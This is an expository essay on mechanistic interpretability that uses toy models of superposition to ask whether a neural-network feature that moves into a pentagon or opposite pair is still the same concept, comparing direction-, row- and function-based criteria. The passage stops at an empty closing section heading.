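# Whether a feature that changes its geometric arrangement in a neural network is still the same concept

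## What is a feature, and what does it mean for one to sit in a pentagon?

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as an image or a sentence, into lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its output from them. Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out what those numbers stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Researchers usually describe a network in terms of its features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a mention of a dog in a sentence. We can picture a layer as a space with one dimension for each number in its list. On the most common view, each feature has a direction in that space, and the distance along it records how strongly the feature is present.

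A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap. In small experimental networks, the overlapping directions form regular arrangements such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The arrangement depends partly on how often the features occur in the training data, so a feature that has its own dimension under some conditions may sit at the corner of a pentagon under others. It is then unclear whether the network still has the same concept, in the sense that its representation of the feature still stands for the same thing. Interpretability research and the philosophy of mental representation both bear on this question, and small networks make it precise enough to work through numerically.

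### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of n numbers, x_1 to x_n, and each number counts as one feature. The numbers are synthetic stand-ins for properties that a real network might track, such as a floppy ear in a picture. On any given input, each x_i is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity imitates natural data, where most properties are absent most of the time. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King.

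The network squeezes the n numbers into a hidden layer with only m dimensions, by the rule h = Wx. The matrix W has one column per feature, and the column W_i is the feature direction, the arrow in the hidden layer along which the network writes feature i. If feature i alone is active, h is x_i times W_i. If several features are active, their arrows add up. The network then tries to recover the original list from h:

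x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. The same matrix serves for writing and for reading, which removes any doubt about which arrow belongs to which feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, the weight that an error on that feature carries.

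Writing out the reading of a single feature shows where trouble comes from:

x'_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, the sum of contributions from every other active feature whose arrow is not at right angles to W_i. The dot product W_i·W_j is zero when the two arrows are at right angles, positive when the angle between them is smaller than that, and negative when it is larger.

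### Why overlap pays

Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. Adapting an earlier result on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of a linear version as roughly

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the network gives more features an arrow of length 1, a gain called the feature benefit. The second sum measures interference, and because of the square it penalizes arrows equally for leaning together and for pointing apart. A linear network does best by keeping the m most important features at right angles and dropping the rest.

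The ReLU breaks that symmetry. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The loss then becomes

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

If W_j points away from W_i, the dot product is negative, so the ReLU sets the false reading of feature j to zero and the overlap causes no error. This holds only when features are active one at a time, which is why sparsity matters. With five features, about 26% of inputs have two or more active at 80% sparsity, and about 8% do at 90%.

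*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out the smallest case. Two features share one dimension, and each is either on (1), with probability p, or off (0). The network can dedicate the dimension to the first feature and always output 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can point the two arrows in opposite directions, so that h is the first value minus the second, and read positive values of h as the first feature and negative values as the second. This is exact when at most one feature is on. When both are on, they cancel, so h is zero and the network outputs 0 for both, which gives an expected squared error of 2p². The shared arrangement has the lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, for example, its error is 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the dedicated one.

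How well the shared features can be recovered depends on the readout. In the same example, recovery with a ReLU readout approaches perfect as p falls, whereas the best purely linear readout never explains more than half of either feature's variance.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. This matters because directions can be well spread out and still lose information on some inputs. Three vectors of equal length at 120 degrees to one another sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active produces the same hidden-layer values as an input with none active. The same happens when all five features in a regular pentagon are equally active.

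The pentagon comes from an experiment by Elhage and colleagues with five features of differing importance and a hidden layer of two dimensions. When all the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five as a pentagon.

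The pentagon produces false readings that the opposite pairs do not. Suppose five arrows of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart, there is no bias, and only the first feature is on, at full strength. Going round the pentagon, the five readings before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0, but the first feature's two neighbors still read 0.31 when they should read 0. Trained networks reduce this positive interference with a slightly negative bias, and they lengthen the arrows to restore the signal lost to the bias.

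With a bias of −0.447 and arrows of length 1.203, an input of 1 would still give an output of 1, and the neighbors' outputs would be zero. But an input of 0.5 would give only 0.28. A pentagon can therefore recover a strong feature accurately while distorting a weak one.

### How much of a dimension a feature gets

To describe these arrangements feature by feature, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

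D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature. The denominator projects every arrow, including the feature's own, onto the direction of feature i, and so measures how much traffic that direction carries. Rotating the whole set of arrows together leaves D_i unchanged, and so does lengthening them all by the same factor.

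When a feature has its own dimension, every other arrow is at right angles to its arrow and contributes nothing. If its arrow has length 1, the result is 1/1 = 1.

In an opposite pair, the partner's arrow is the negative of the feature's arrow, so their dot product is −1. Squaring that gives 1, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

In a regular pentagon, each feature has two neighbors at 72 degrees and two others at 144 degrees. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator of D_i is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so D_i = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

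We can calculate the same figures more simply. When a group of features shares its dimensions evenly, each feature's share is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features.

| Arrangement | Features in the group | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
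| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. All these figures are polytopes, which here means the shapes formed by the feature directions. Other interpretability work uses the same word for the regions into which ReLU units divide activation space. A feature that the network has not learned has dimensionality 0.

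The fractions matter because trained networks produce them. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and measured the average number of dimensions per feature. As sparsity rose, the average plateaued at 1 and then at 1/2, where the features had formed opposite pairs, instead of falling smoothly. The values for individual features clustered at the fractions in the table.

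This also explains what it means for a feature to sit in a pentagon when the layer has 30 dimensions. The network divides its features into small groups, and each group occupies a few dimensions at right angles to those of every other group. For example, five features might form a pentagon in two dimensions while two more point in opposite directions along a third. Together the seven form a pentagonal bipyramid, but the five in the pentagon get 2/5 of a dimension each and the other two get 1/2 each, rather than all seven getting 3/7. Features in different groups do not interfere with each other, so only four other features can interfere with a feature in a pentagon, whatever the size of the layer.

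How features are arranged depends on which ones occur together in the data. In further experiments with two hidden dimensions, networks tended to put features that occur together at right angles, or side by side if there was no room for that. They tended to put features that never occur together opposite each other, where interference does the least harm.

None of this establishes that large networks contain pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a different training objective forms one large shared block where the ReLU model forms small polytopes, and that correlated data can produce clusters and rings. In trained language models, researchers have found some quantities that vary along curves and some concepts that take up several dimensions. The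 pentagon is best treated as a test case, because everything about it can be calculated and any account of when a concept stays the same should apply to it.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Elhage and colleagues found "feature" hard to define and considered three working definitions. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. They thought this missed something, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. A narrower definition limits features to properties humans can understand, which would exclude anything unfamiliar that a network discovers, such as a chemical structure that helps a model like AlphaFold predict how proteins fold. The third, which they had in mind while writing, defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit in a layer). They conceded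 that this definition is slightly circular and warned against settling on any definition too early.

The third definition identifies a feature by reference to an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. It was not designed for changes of arrangement, but applied to them, it implies that a feature remains the one the larger network would have singled out, however the small network arranges its arrows. A move into a pentagon therefore doesn't change which property is under discussion, but the definition leaves open whether the small network still represents that property.

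The confusion behind this is general. Iwan Williams, a philosopher, pointed out in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024) that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for something outside it. An influential 2020 paper on circuits in image networks describes features as connected by weights, which places them inside the network, but elsewhere it describes neurons that recognize dog-related features, which places them in the image. Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" for a property of the input, but in places they call a curve detector, which is inside the network, a feature.

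*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a neuron's activity or a direction in a layer. The content is the external condition that the vehicle represents, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Vehicles act on one another to produce the network's output, and their contents help explain why they interact as they do. What a network represents and which parts of it do the representing are separate research questions.

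*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a study of how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, uses separate terms for a pattern in the input ("feature"), the direction and strength with which a layer encodes it ("feature vector"), and the degree to which the pattern is present in a given input ("feature activation").

In the toy model, the vehicle is the arrow W_i and the activity along it, and the content, if all has gone well, is the property that x_i stands in for. The vehicle clearly changes when features move into a pentagon. Two features that were at right angles had a dot product of 0, and as neighbors in a pentagon they have a dot product of 0.31. Each feature's share of a dimension falls from 1 to 2/5, and activity along its arrow can now come from five sources instead of one. No rotation of the whole set of arrows would undo these changes, so the features have been reconfigured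 and not just rotated. Whether the content also changes is still an open question.

Feature 3 keeps its number when the arrangement changes because the experimenter assigns that number to a property of the data. The label doesn't show that the network represents the property, or that it still represents it in the same way. In the five-feature experiment with no sparsity, for example, x_3 is present in every input, but nothing in the hidden layer represents it. Whether the concept stays the same must therefore depend on something about the network, and there are three main candidates. On a direction-based criterion, the concept is the same if the feature keeps its direction, or at least its angles to the other features. On a functional criterion, it is the same if the feature responds to the same inputs and the network recovers it with the same values. On a causal-role criterion, it is the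 same if the feature has the same causes and effects inside the network, which researchers test by intervening on it.

The last two can lead to different answers, even though neither depends on the geometry. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by strength. They rate the claim that a value can be read from a layer as much weaker than the claim that the network's behavior depends on that value, because a decoder may find information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

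## Does one feature really move, or are two networks being compared?

Each of these criteria compares a feature before and after a change, which only makes sense if a single feature went through the change. But much of the evidence about rearranged features comes from comparing networks that researchers trained separately. In the five-feature experiment, for example, Elhage and colleagues trained a different network at each level of sparsity, so no feature moved from an opposite pair to the corner of a pentagon.

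Researchers use "phase change" to mean differences between networks, sudden changes in one network during training, and shifts in a probability distribution over all possible networks. Of these, only a change during training can happen to a single feature over time.

### Networks trained separately

To find out when a feature gets its own dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often the features were active, from always to 1% of the time. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting phase diagram has three regions with sharp boundaries. Networks ignore the second feature in one region, store both features as an opposite pair in another, and give the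 second feature the whole dimension in the third.

As with features that are simply on or off, the boundaries depend on whether ignoring one feature or storing both as an opposite pair gives the lower loss. The losses are different here because an active feature can take any value between 0 and 1. If each feature is active with probability p and both matter equally, a network that ignores one feature does best by always outputting that feature's average value, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The opposite pair makes errors only when both features are active. Each reading is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the loss is p²/3.

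The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that the opposite pair is better, and above it ignoring a feature is better. Where the curves cross, the pair's loss is rising with a slope of 0.38 and the other loss with a slope of 0.05. The lowest achievable loss therefore has a kink at that point, and the best weights jump from one setting to the other. Physicists call such a change first-order, and Elhage and colleagues confirmed analytically that theirs is. If the second feature's importance falls to 0.1, the crossing moves to p = 0.16.

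For three features and two hidden dimensions, "Toy Models of Superposition" compares arrangements that drop a feature with arrangements that put two features in an opposite pair and give the third its own dimension. Its diagram shows which arrangement works best as feature sparsity and importance vary, and a feature can have a whole dimension in one region and half of one in another. If all three features matter equally, the data doesn't determine which one gets its own dimension. Two networks trained on identical data from different random weights could therefore differ on this, and it would be a mistake to say that a feature had moved between them.

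Some differences between networks are gradual. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of hidden dimensions. Narrow networks represented only some of the features. The represented fraction rose continuously with width until it reached 1, at a critical width that grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. The fraction changed smoothly from network to network even though each feature in a narrow network had either an arrow of substantial length or almost none. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) derives both abrupt and continuous transitions for linear networks as the experimenter varies the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights.

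### One network during training

An apparent difference between networks may only reflect a stage in training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes toy models with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, enough for every feature to have its own. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at 95% sparsity, and about 82% at 99%. In repeat runs of 8,000 steps, every feature had a dedicated dimension. The network has fewer chances to learn rare features, so the shorter runs had stopped before the features finished separating.

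Elhage and colleagues followed the dimensionality of every feature through one training run that ended with all the features in opposite pairs. Some features jumped from one dimensionality to another and swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at each jump, very slightly at the first and more at the second. The team suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers a theory of a similar pattern in two-layer networks, in which the loss stays nearly flat for long periods and falls rapidly each time the network learns a new feature. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), this kind of account fits early training and simple settings best.

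Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain why the jumps run between particular fractions. In 3,200 networks with 1,024 features each, the features' dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the number of hidden dimensions, so hardly any room was unused. They proved that when the sum is exact, the features divide into groups at right angles to one another, and the arrows within each group cover its dimensions evenly. A feature's dimensionality is then the squared length of its arrow divided by a constant for the group, so features in the same group with arrows of equal length get equal shares of its dimensions. They also argue that training tends to preserve these arrangements if all features are equally sparse.

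### A shift in the Bayesian posterior

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied training and probability side by side in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their network has six features and two hidden dimensions, and exactly one feature is active on each input. They proved that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, meaning weight settings where the loss has zero slope in every direction. Training slows near these points, so the loss plateaus.

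| Arrangement | Features with an arrow | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon that outputs the missing feature's average | 5 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The learning coefficient measures complexity and, for these arrangements, equals half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights changes the loss. A pentagon leaves the sixth feature's arrow (two numbers) and bias (one number) partly free, whereas a hexagon fixes all three, so the coefficient rises by 3/2 from pentagon to hexagon.

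In Bayesian statistics, the posterior gives every possible setting of the weights a probability in light of the data. With n training examples, the region around an arrangement has a score of approximately

nL + λ log n + c

where L is the loss, λ is the learning coefficient and c depends mainly on how probable the weights were before any data. A lower score means a higher probability. The hexagon's score minus the pentagon's is −0.02055n + 1.5 log n + 2.75. At 300 examples this comes to about +5.1, which favors the pentagon, and at 1,000 examples it comes to −7.4, which favors the hexagon. The sign changes at about 601 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior, they found the shift from pentagons to hexagons at between 600 and 700 examples.

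They then trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square. Some runs went from the square to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with the extra output. In that last transition, the network learns to output the missing feature's average value of 1/12, without rearranging any features. None of the runs went on to the hexagon, although the posterior strongly favors it at 1,000 examples.

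Chen and colleagues conclude that there is "no *necessary* relation" between transitions in the posterior and transitions in training, since two regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. They conjecture that the transitions seen in training have counterparts in the posterior, though their analysis was inconclusive for two of those transitions. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) gives a mathematical relation between training and the posterior, in which the places where gradient descent settles follow the posterior, adjusted for how accessible each region is.

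The posterior is a probability distribution over networks, not a single network with six arrows. As the amount of data grows, probability shifts from pentagons to hexagons, but no pentagon becomes a hexagon. Even if we treat a Bayesian learner as a single thing that keeps updating, it gives some weight to every arrangement at once, so the sixth feature's arrow has no single position from which it could move.

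The change from square to pentagon during training, by contrast, happens within one network. The four arrows of a square form two opposite pairs, so the features move from opposite pairs into a pentagon. Each of the four features goes from 1/2 of a dimension to 2/5. If the arrows keep their order, three of the right angles between neighbors narrow to 72 degrees, and the fourth widens to 144 degrees to make room for the new arrow.

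### Keeping a concept and sharing one

If we follow one network through training, we can ask whether it kept its concept of a feature. Two points on a phase diagram are separately trained networks, so we can only ask whether they share a concept. Both questions are reasonable, but they need different evidence. Within one training run, the hidden layer is the same space throughout, so we can follow an arrow from step to step. We can't match arrows by direction across separately trained networks, because rotating all the arrows in a toy model together leaves its behavior exactly the same. We can only compare the arrows' lengths and the angles between them.

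An experimenter could move one network across the phase diagram by continuing to train it while changing the sparsity of its data. The diagram might not predict the result, because it shows which arrangement is best for given data, and a network may not reach that arrangement. In Chen and colleagues' work, pentagons stayed pentagons when a better arrangement existed.

### Does continuous training preserve a concept?

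Even when a feature can be traced through training, its history alone doesn't settle whether it is still the same concept. A series of small changes can add up to a different concept, and a concept can remain the same through a sudden jump.

Ivanov and colleagues describe training, in the limit of very small steps, as a continuous flow of WᵀW, the table of all the arrows' lengths and overlaps. In that limit, a feature that jumps from 1/2 to 2/5 moves quickly but still passes through the values in between. Real training takes finite steps, so every update is a small jump, and any threshold for how large a jump counts as a break would be arbitrary.

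How sudden a change looks also depends on the quantity we measure and the size of the network. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) analyzed linear networks that start with very small weights. Early in training, the networks' directions lined up with those in the data while the loss stayed at its starting value. The loss fell only later, as the networks strengthened these directions, beginning with the most important. Dating the change from the loss curve would therefore put it too late. In a finite network the later phase happens in steps, but in the limit of very large networks the steps merge into a continuous process. If a jump ended a concept, the concept's survival would depend on the size of the network.

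We also can't infer from the speed of a change how much accuracy the network loses on the features it already represented. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, a square recovers its four features perfectly. After the change to a pentagon, each of them contributes about 0.0026 to the loss, but the network also represents a fifth feature that it previously missed. That loss of accuracy may matter to whether the concepts are the same, but if it does, it matters just as much after a change of ten steps as after one of ten thousand.

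A smooth change doesn't guarantee that a feature is still the same concept. We can gradually blend any network's weights into those of any other network of the same shape, so a smooth path connects every arrangement to every other. Counting only the paths that training actually takes would rule out most of these, but it still wouldn't tell us what to track along the path. Suppose feature 1 has the arrow (1, 0) and feature 2 has the arrow (0, 1), and both arrows slowly rotate by 90 degrees while the network's output stays the same. Feature 1's arrow ends at (0, 1), where feature 2's arrow began. We could say that feature 1 has moved, or that the direction (0, 1) has gone from representing feature 2 to representing feature 1. Both descriptions fit the same smooth change, so we can't use continuity to choose between them until we have said whether a concept belongs to a moving arrow or a fixed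 direction.

A feature can also move smoothly until the network can no longer distinguish it from another. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an agent that stores three features in two dimensions and chooses between two actions. Its choices affect which features occur together, and therefore which arrangement is best. In the best arrangement, feature 2 shares a line with feature 1 if the agent takes the second action less than about 38% of the time, and with feature 3 if it does so more than about 62% of the time. In each case, the remaining feature gets its own dimension. Between those rates, the best arrangement changes gradually. At 50%, minimizing the paper's loss puts feature 2 at about 52 degrees to each of the other two.

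Suppose the agent shifts steadily from the first action to the second and always adopts the best arrangement. Feature 3 then moves smoothly from its own dimension to a line it shares with feature 2. A linear readout can't separate two features on the same line if both are active, but there is no single step at which that ability is lost.

Barez and colleagues report that a language model's induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, can turn during training into components that help the model pick up a task from a few examples. These components have a continuous history even though their function changes. Barez and colleagues also report the reverse, in which an algorithm persists while different components come to carry it out.

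Continuity can still show which earlier vector a later one developed from, and so which two to compare, but it doesn't establish whether they represent the same concept.

### What the input number settles

We don't need continuity to identify features in the toy model, because each feature has a fixed input number. Training compares the third output with the third input, so the column W_3 corresponds to x_3 at every training step and in every network.

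If all features are equally important and equally frequent, exchanging two features' arrows and biases leaves the loss unchanged, so the geometry alone cannot show which feature is which. Six such features can form 72 different pentagons, because any of the six can be missing and the other five can be arranged in 12 orders. Chen and colleagues treat all 72 as one phase. Their transitions therefore describe changes in the whole shape, and the features in it can be identified only by their input numbers.

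This makes the toy model useful for exposing bad criteria. Suppose we matched each arrow with the later arrow closest to it in direction. In the rotation example, we would match the early feature 2 with the late feature 1, and we can see from the numbers that this is wrong.

However, the features' numbers cannot establish what makes a concept the same. A feature keeps its number even after the network has dropped it, so a sound criterion for sameness must sometimes disagree with the numbers. Agreement with them therefore cannot be what makes the criterion sound in other cases.

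Trained language models have no such numbers. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature found in one checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) has no automatic counterpart in another. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) traces features through seven checkpoints of two small language models, matching them by the inputs that activate them. Those inputs settled early, but the direction in which each feature influenced the model's predictions kept changing for much of training. Matching features by direction instead could have made the same training run look like a succession of different features.

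## Is it the same concept only if it keeps its direction?

Matching features by direction makes sense only if a feature's direction is part of what makes it the concept it is. In the strictest version of this idea, feature 3 remains the same concept only as long as the arrow W_3 points the same way in the hidden layer. A more lenient version first rotates all the arrows together to best line up the old set with the new one, then checks whether W_3 still matches. The most relaxed version ignores where the arrows point and compares only their lengths and the angles between them. The matrix WᵀW records both, because its entry in row i and column j is the dot product W_i·W_j.

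### Rotating every arrow at once

A short piece of algebra rules out the strict form. Let O be any rotation of the hidden layer, or a mirror reflection, and replace W with OW, which turns every arrow. The toy model's output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so W affects it only through WᵀW, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

Here OᵀO cancels because Oᵀ undoes O, so the rotated network gives the same output as the original for every input. Rotating a pentagon by 72 degrees, for example, moves each arrow to where its neighbor was. Under the strict form, none of the five features is the same concept as before, even though the network's behavior hasn't changed.

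Gradient descent in very small steps never turns the arrows while keeping their lengths and the angles between them fixed, because the loss is the same for every rotated copy of the network and so has no slope in the direction of a rotation. But an experimenter could stop training, replace W with OW and resume. Under plain gradient descent, the network would then produce the same outputs at every later step as it would have without the interruption, so it is hard to see what concept it could have lost.

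This argument does not rule out the two looser forms. They are the same test when we apply them exactly and to the whole set of arrows, because we can rotate or reflect one set onto another if and only if both have the same WᵀW. They differ when the fit is imperfect, because the best rotation then leaves each feature off by its own angle.

Chen and colleagues observed a square change to a pentagon within single training runs, and this change shows how large these angles can be. If the arrows keep their order, the four old features start at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and end at 0, 72, 144 and 216, with the new feature at 288. The best overall rotation turns the square back by 27 degrees, but none of the four old features then lines up with its new direction. Two are still 9 degrees away, and the two beside the new feature are 27 degrees away.

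### One row of WᵀW, before and after

Row i of WᵀW lists feature i's overlap with every feature, including itself, so we can use it to track how one feature changes. Suppose feature 1 starts with a dimension to itself and an arrow of length 1, and ends in a pentagon. In the pentagon that Chen and colleagues analyzed, each arrow has length 1.17046, so each feature's overlap with itself is 1.17046² = 1.37. Its overlap with each neighbor is 1.37 × cos 72° = 0.42, and its overlap with each of the other two features is 1.37 × cos 144° = −1.11. If we number the features in order around the pentagon, feature 1's row changes as follows.

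| Arrangement | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 1.37 | 0.42 | −1.11 | −1.11 | 0.42 |

Every entry is different. The row also gives feature 1's reading before the bias and the ReLU, so each entry is the amount by which a feature raises or lowers that reading.

Ivanov and colleagues point out that a feature's row is enough to determine its dimensionality. But dimensionality would be a poor substitute for the row. Eight arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a cube each have a dimensionality of 3/8, the same as in a square antiprism. In the cube, every arrow has another directly opposite it, with a dot product of −1, while in the antiprism the most nearly opposite arrow has a dot product of −0.80.

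If a feature must keep the same row to remain the same concept, a feature that moves from its own dimension into a pentagon becomes a new concept. But this conclusion follows from the definition of a reconfiguration alone, regardless of what the network does with the feature, so the criterion needs independent support.

Taken literally, this criterion also counts far too many changes as changes of concept. When a fifth feature joins four arranged in a square, the rows of WᵀW for all four old features change. Nearly every training step alters WᵀW slightly, so hardly any concept would last for two steps. A workable version would have to require only that the rows stay similar enough.

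The network can also treat a feature differently even if its row of WᵀW stays the same. Suppose we leave the pentagon's arrows alone, so that WᵀW doesn't change, and set every bias to −3. The largest reading any feature can get is about 2.2 (1.37 + 0.42 + 0.42), when it and its two neighbors are all fully active. That is too small to offset the bias, so the network would output zero for every input.

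### A feature that stays put while others move in

A feature's position relative to other features can also change while its own arrow stays the same. Suppose feature 1 has the arrow (1, 0) and no other feature uses the horizontal axis. If feature 2 then moves to (−1, 0), the two form an opposite pair, but feature 1's arrow keeps its length and direction.

Before the move, the horizontal coordinate was 0 only when feature 1 was absent. Now it is also 0 when both features are present at equal strength. A coordinate of 0.3, which used to mean that feature 1 was 0.3, could now come from feature 1 at 0.8 and feature 2 at 0.5. Feature 1's dimensionality has fallen from 1 to 1/2, and anything that still reads along the old direction will also pick up feature 2.

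The same thing happens on a larger scale if W_1 keeps pointing along the horizontal axis while four other arrows move to form a pentagon with it. Keeping the same arrow is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to continue as before. The earlier change does show up in WᵀW, where feature 1's overlap with feature 2 goes from 0 to −1.

### When the axes matter

The rotation argument depends on the toy model's hidden layer having no special axes. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a non-privileged basis, and they give word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, as an example. A layer has a privileged basis if something in the network's design singles out its axes, usually a function such as ReLU that acts on each number in the layer separately. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for the axes of a layer with a privileged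 basis.

Adding a ReLU to a hidden layer can make the direction of its features matter, even if the angle between them stays the same. If two features have arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only feature 2 is active, at full strength, the hidden layer holds (0, 1). The ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the features correctly read 0 and 1. Rotating both arrows by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are still 90 degrees apart. The same input now gives (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). Both features then read 0.5, so the readings no longer show that only feature 2 is active.

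In a layer like this, a feature's direction relative to the neurons affects what the network does, so a criterion for sameness should account for it. But requiring the feature to keep exactly the same direction is too strict. If we swap two neurons along with all their connections, a feature that lay along the first neuron now lies along the second, yet the output is the same, so direction matters only up to a renumbering of the neurons.

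Layers without a privileged basis pose a different problem. The toy model uses the same matrix for writing and reading, but most networks read a layer with separate weights. Elhage and colleagues note that we can then apply a random linear transformation M to the embedding and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, and get an identical model. Besides rotating the arrows, M can stretch and shear them, which changes their lengths and the angles between them.

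For example, two features could have arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), with readers that point in the same two directions. A shear can move feature 2's arrow to (0.5, 1), which is 63 degrees from feature 1's arrow. The inverse shear changes feature 1's reader from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5). That reader's response to feature 2 is still 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the other responses are also unchanged. So the argument that refutes the strict form in the toy model also refutes the relative form in a network with separate readers. In such a network, these changes preserve the table of each reader's response to each feature, which equals WᵀW only if the readers and the arrows are the same.

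Relative geometry still matters somewhat if the layer is noisy. If both coordinates have equal amounts of random noise, the noise variance in feature 1's reading is 25% higher after the shear, because the vector that reads it is longer. The distances between the layer's responses then limit what anyone can recover from it. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a full table of these distances captures the information available in any linear projection of the responses, provided that the noise is first made equal in all directions.

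### What stays fixed within an arrangement

Requiring WᵀW to match exactly is too strict, but Ivanov and colleagues' theory suggests a less arbitrary standard than "similar enough". While WᵀW compares features with one another, they also study the frame operator, F = WWᵀ, which describes how heavily the features together load each direction of the hidden layer.

In one of their examples, a network stores five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. If all the feature vectors have length 1, F has eigenvalue 3/2 in the triangle's plane and 2 along the pair's axis, meaning it multiplies vectors there by those amounts. The eigenvalue would be 5/2 for a pentagon and 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself. These eigenvalues are the group constants, so dividing a feature's squared length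 by its group's eigenvalue gives its dimensionality.

Renumbering the features shuffles the rows and columns of WᵀW but leaves F unchanged, while rotating the hidden layer changes F but not WᵀW. (Ivanov and colleagues write that a rotation would also hide the pattern in WᵀW, but the algebra above shows that it cannot.) Both matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and neither operation affects them, so they describe the arrangement whatever axes and labels we choose. But they don't identify which feature is which, because exchanging rock and scissors changes none of them.

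The theory also separates two kinds of change during training. The multipliers can drift, or a feature's arrow can shift from one group's part of the hidden layer to another's. Ivanov and colleagues show that these shifts stop at the regular arrangements if all features are equally sparse. If the arrows of a pentagon all grow from length 1 to 1.17, every entry of WᵀW grows by 37% in size, but the five features still share the same plane at the same angles. A sensible direction-based criterion would therefore count only changes in a feature's partners or its angles to them.

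This result shows where such movement stops, but not whether the arrangement is stable. The cube and the square antiprism are regular in the same way, yet Ivanov and colleagues note that, of the two, only the antiprism is stable. A network slightly off a regular arrangement might return to it or move to another.

Even this more tolerant criterion implies that a feature becomes a different concept when it moves into a pentagon. To accept that, we would need a reason to think a feature's position relative to other features is part of what it represents.

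### Concepts as positions in a space

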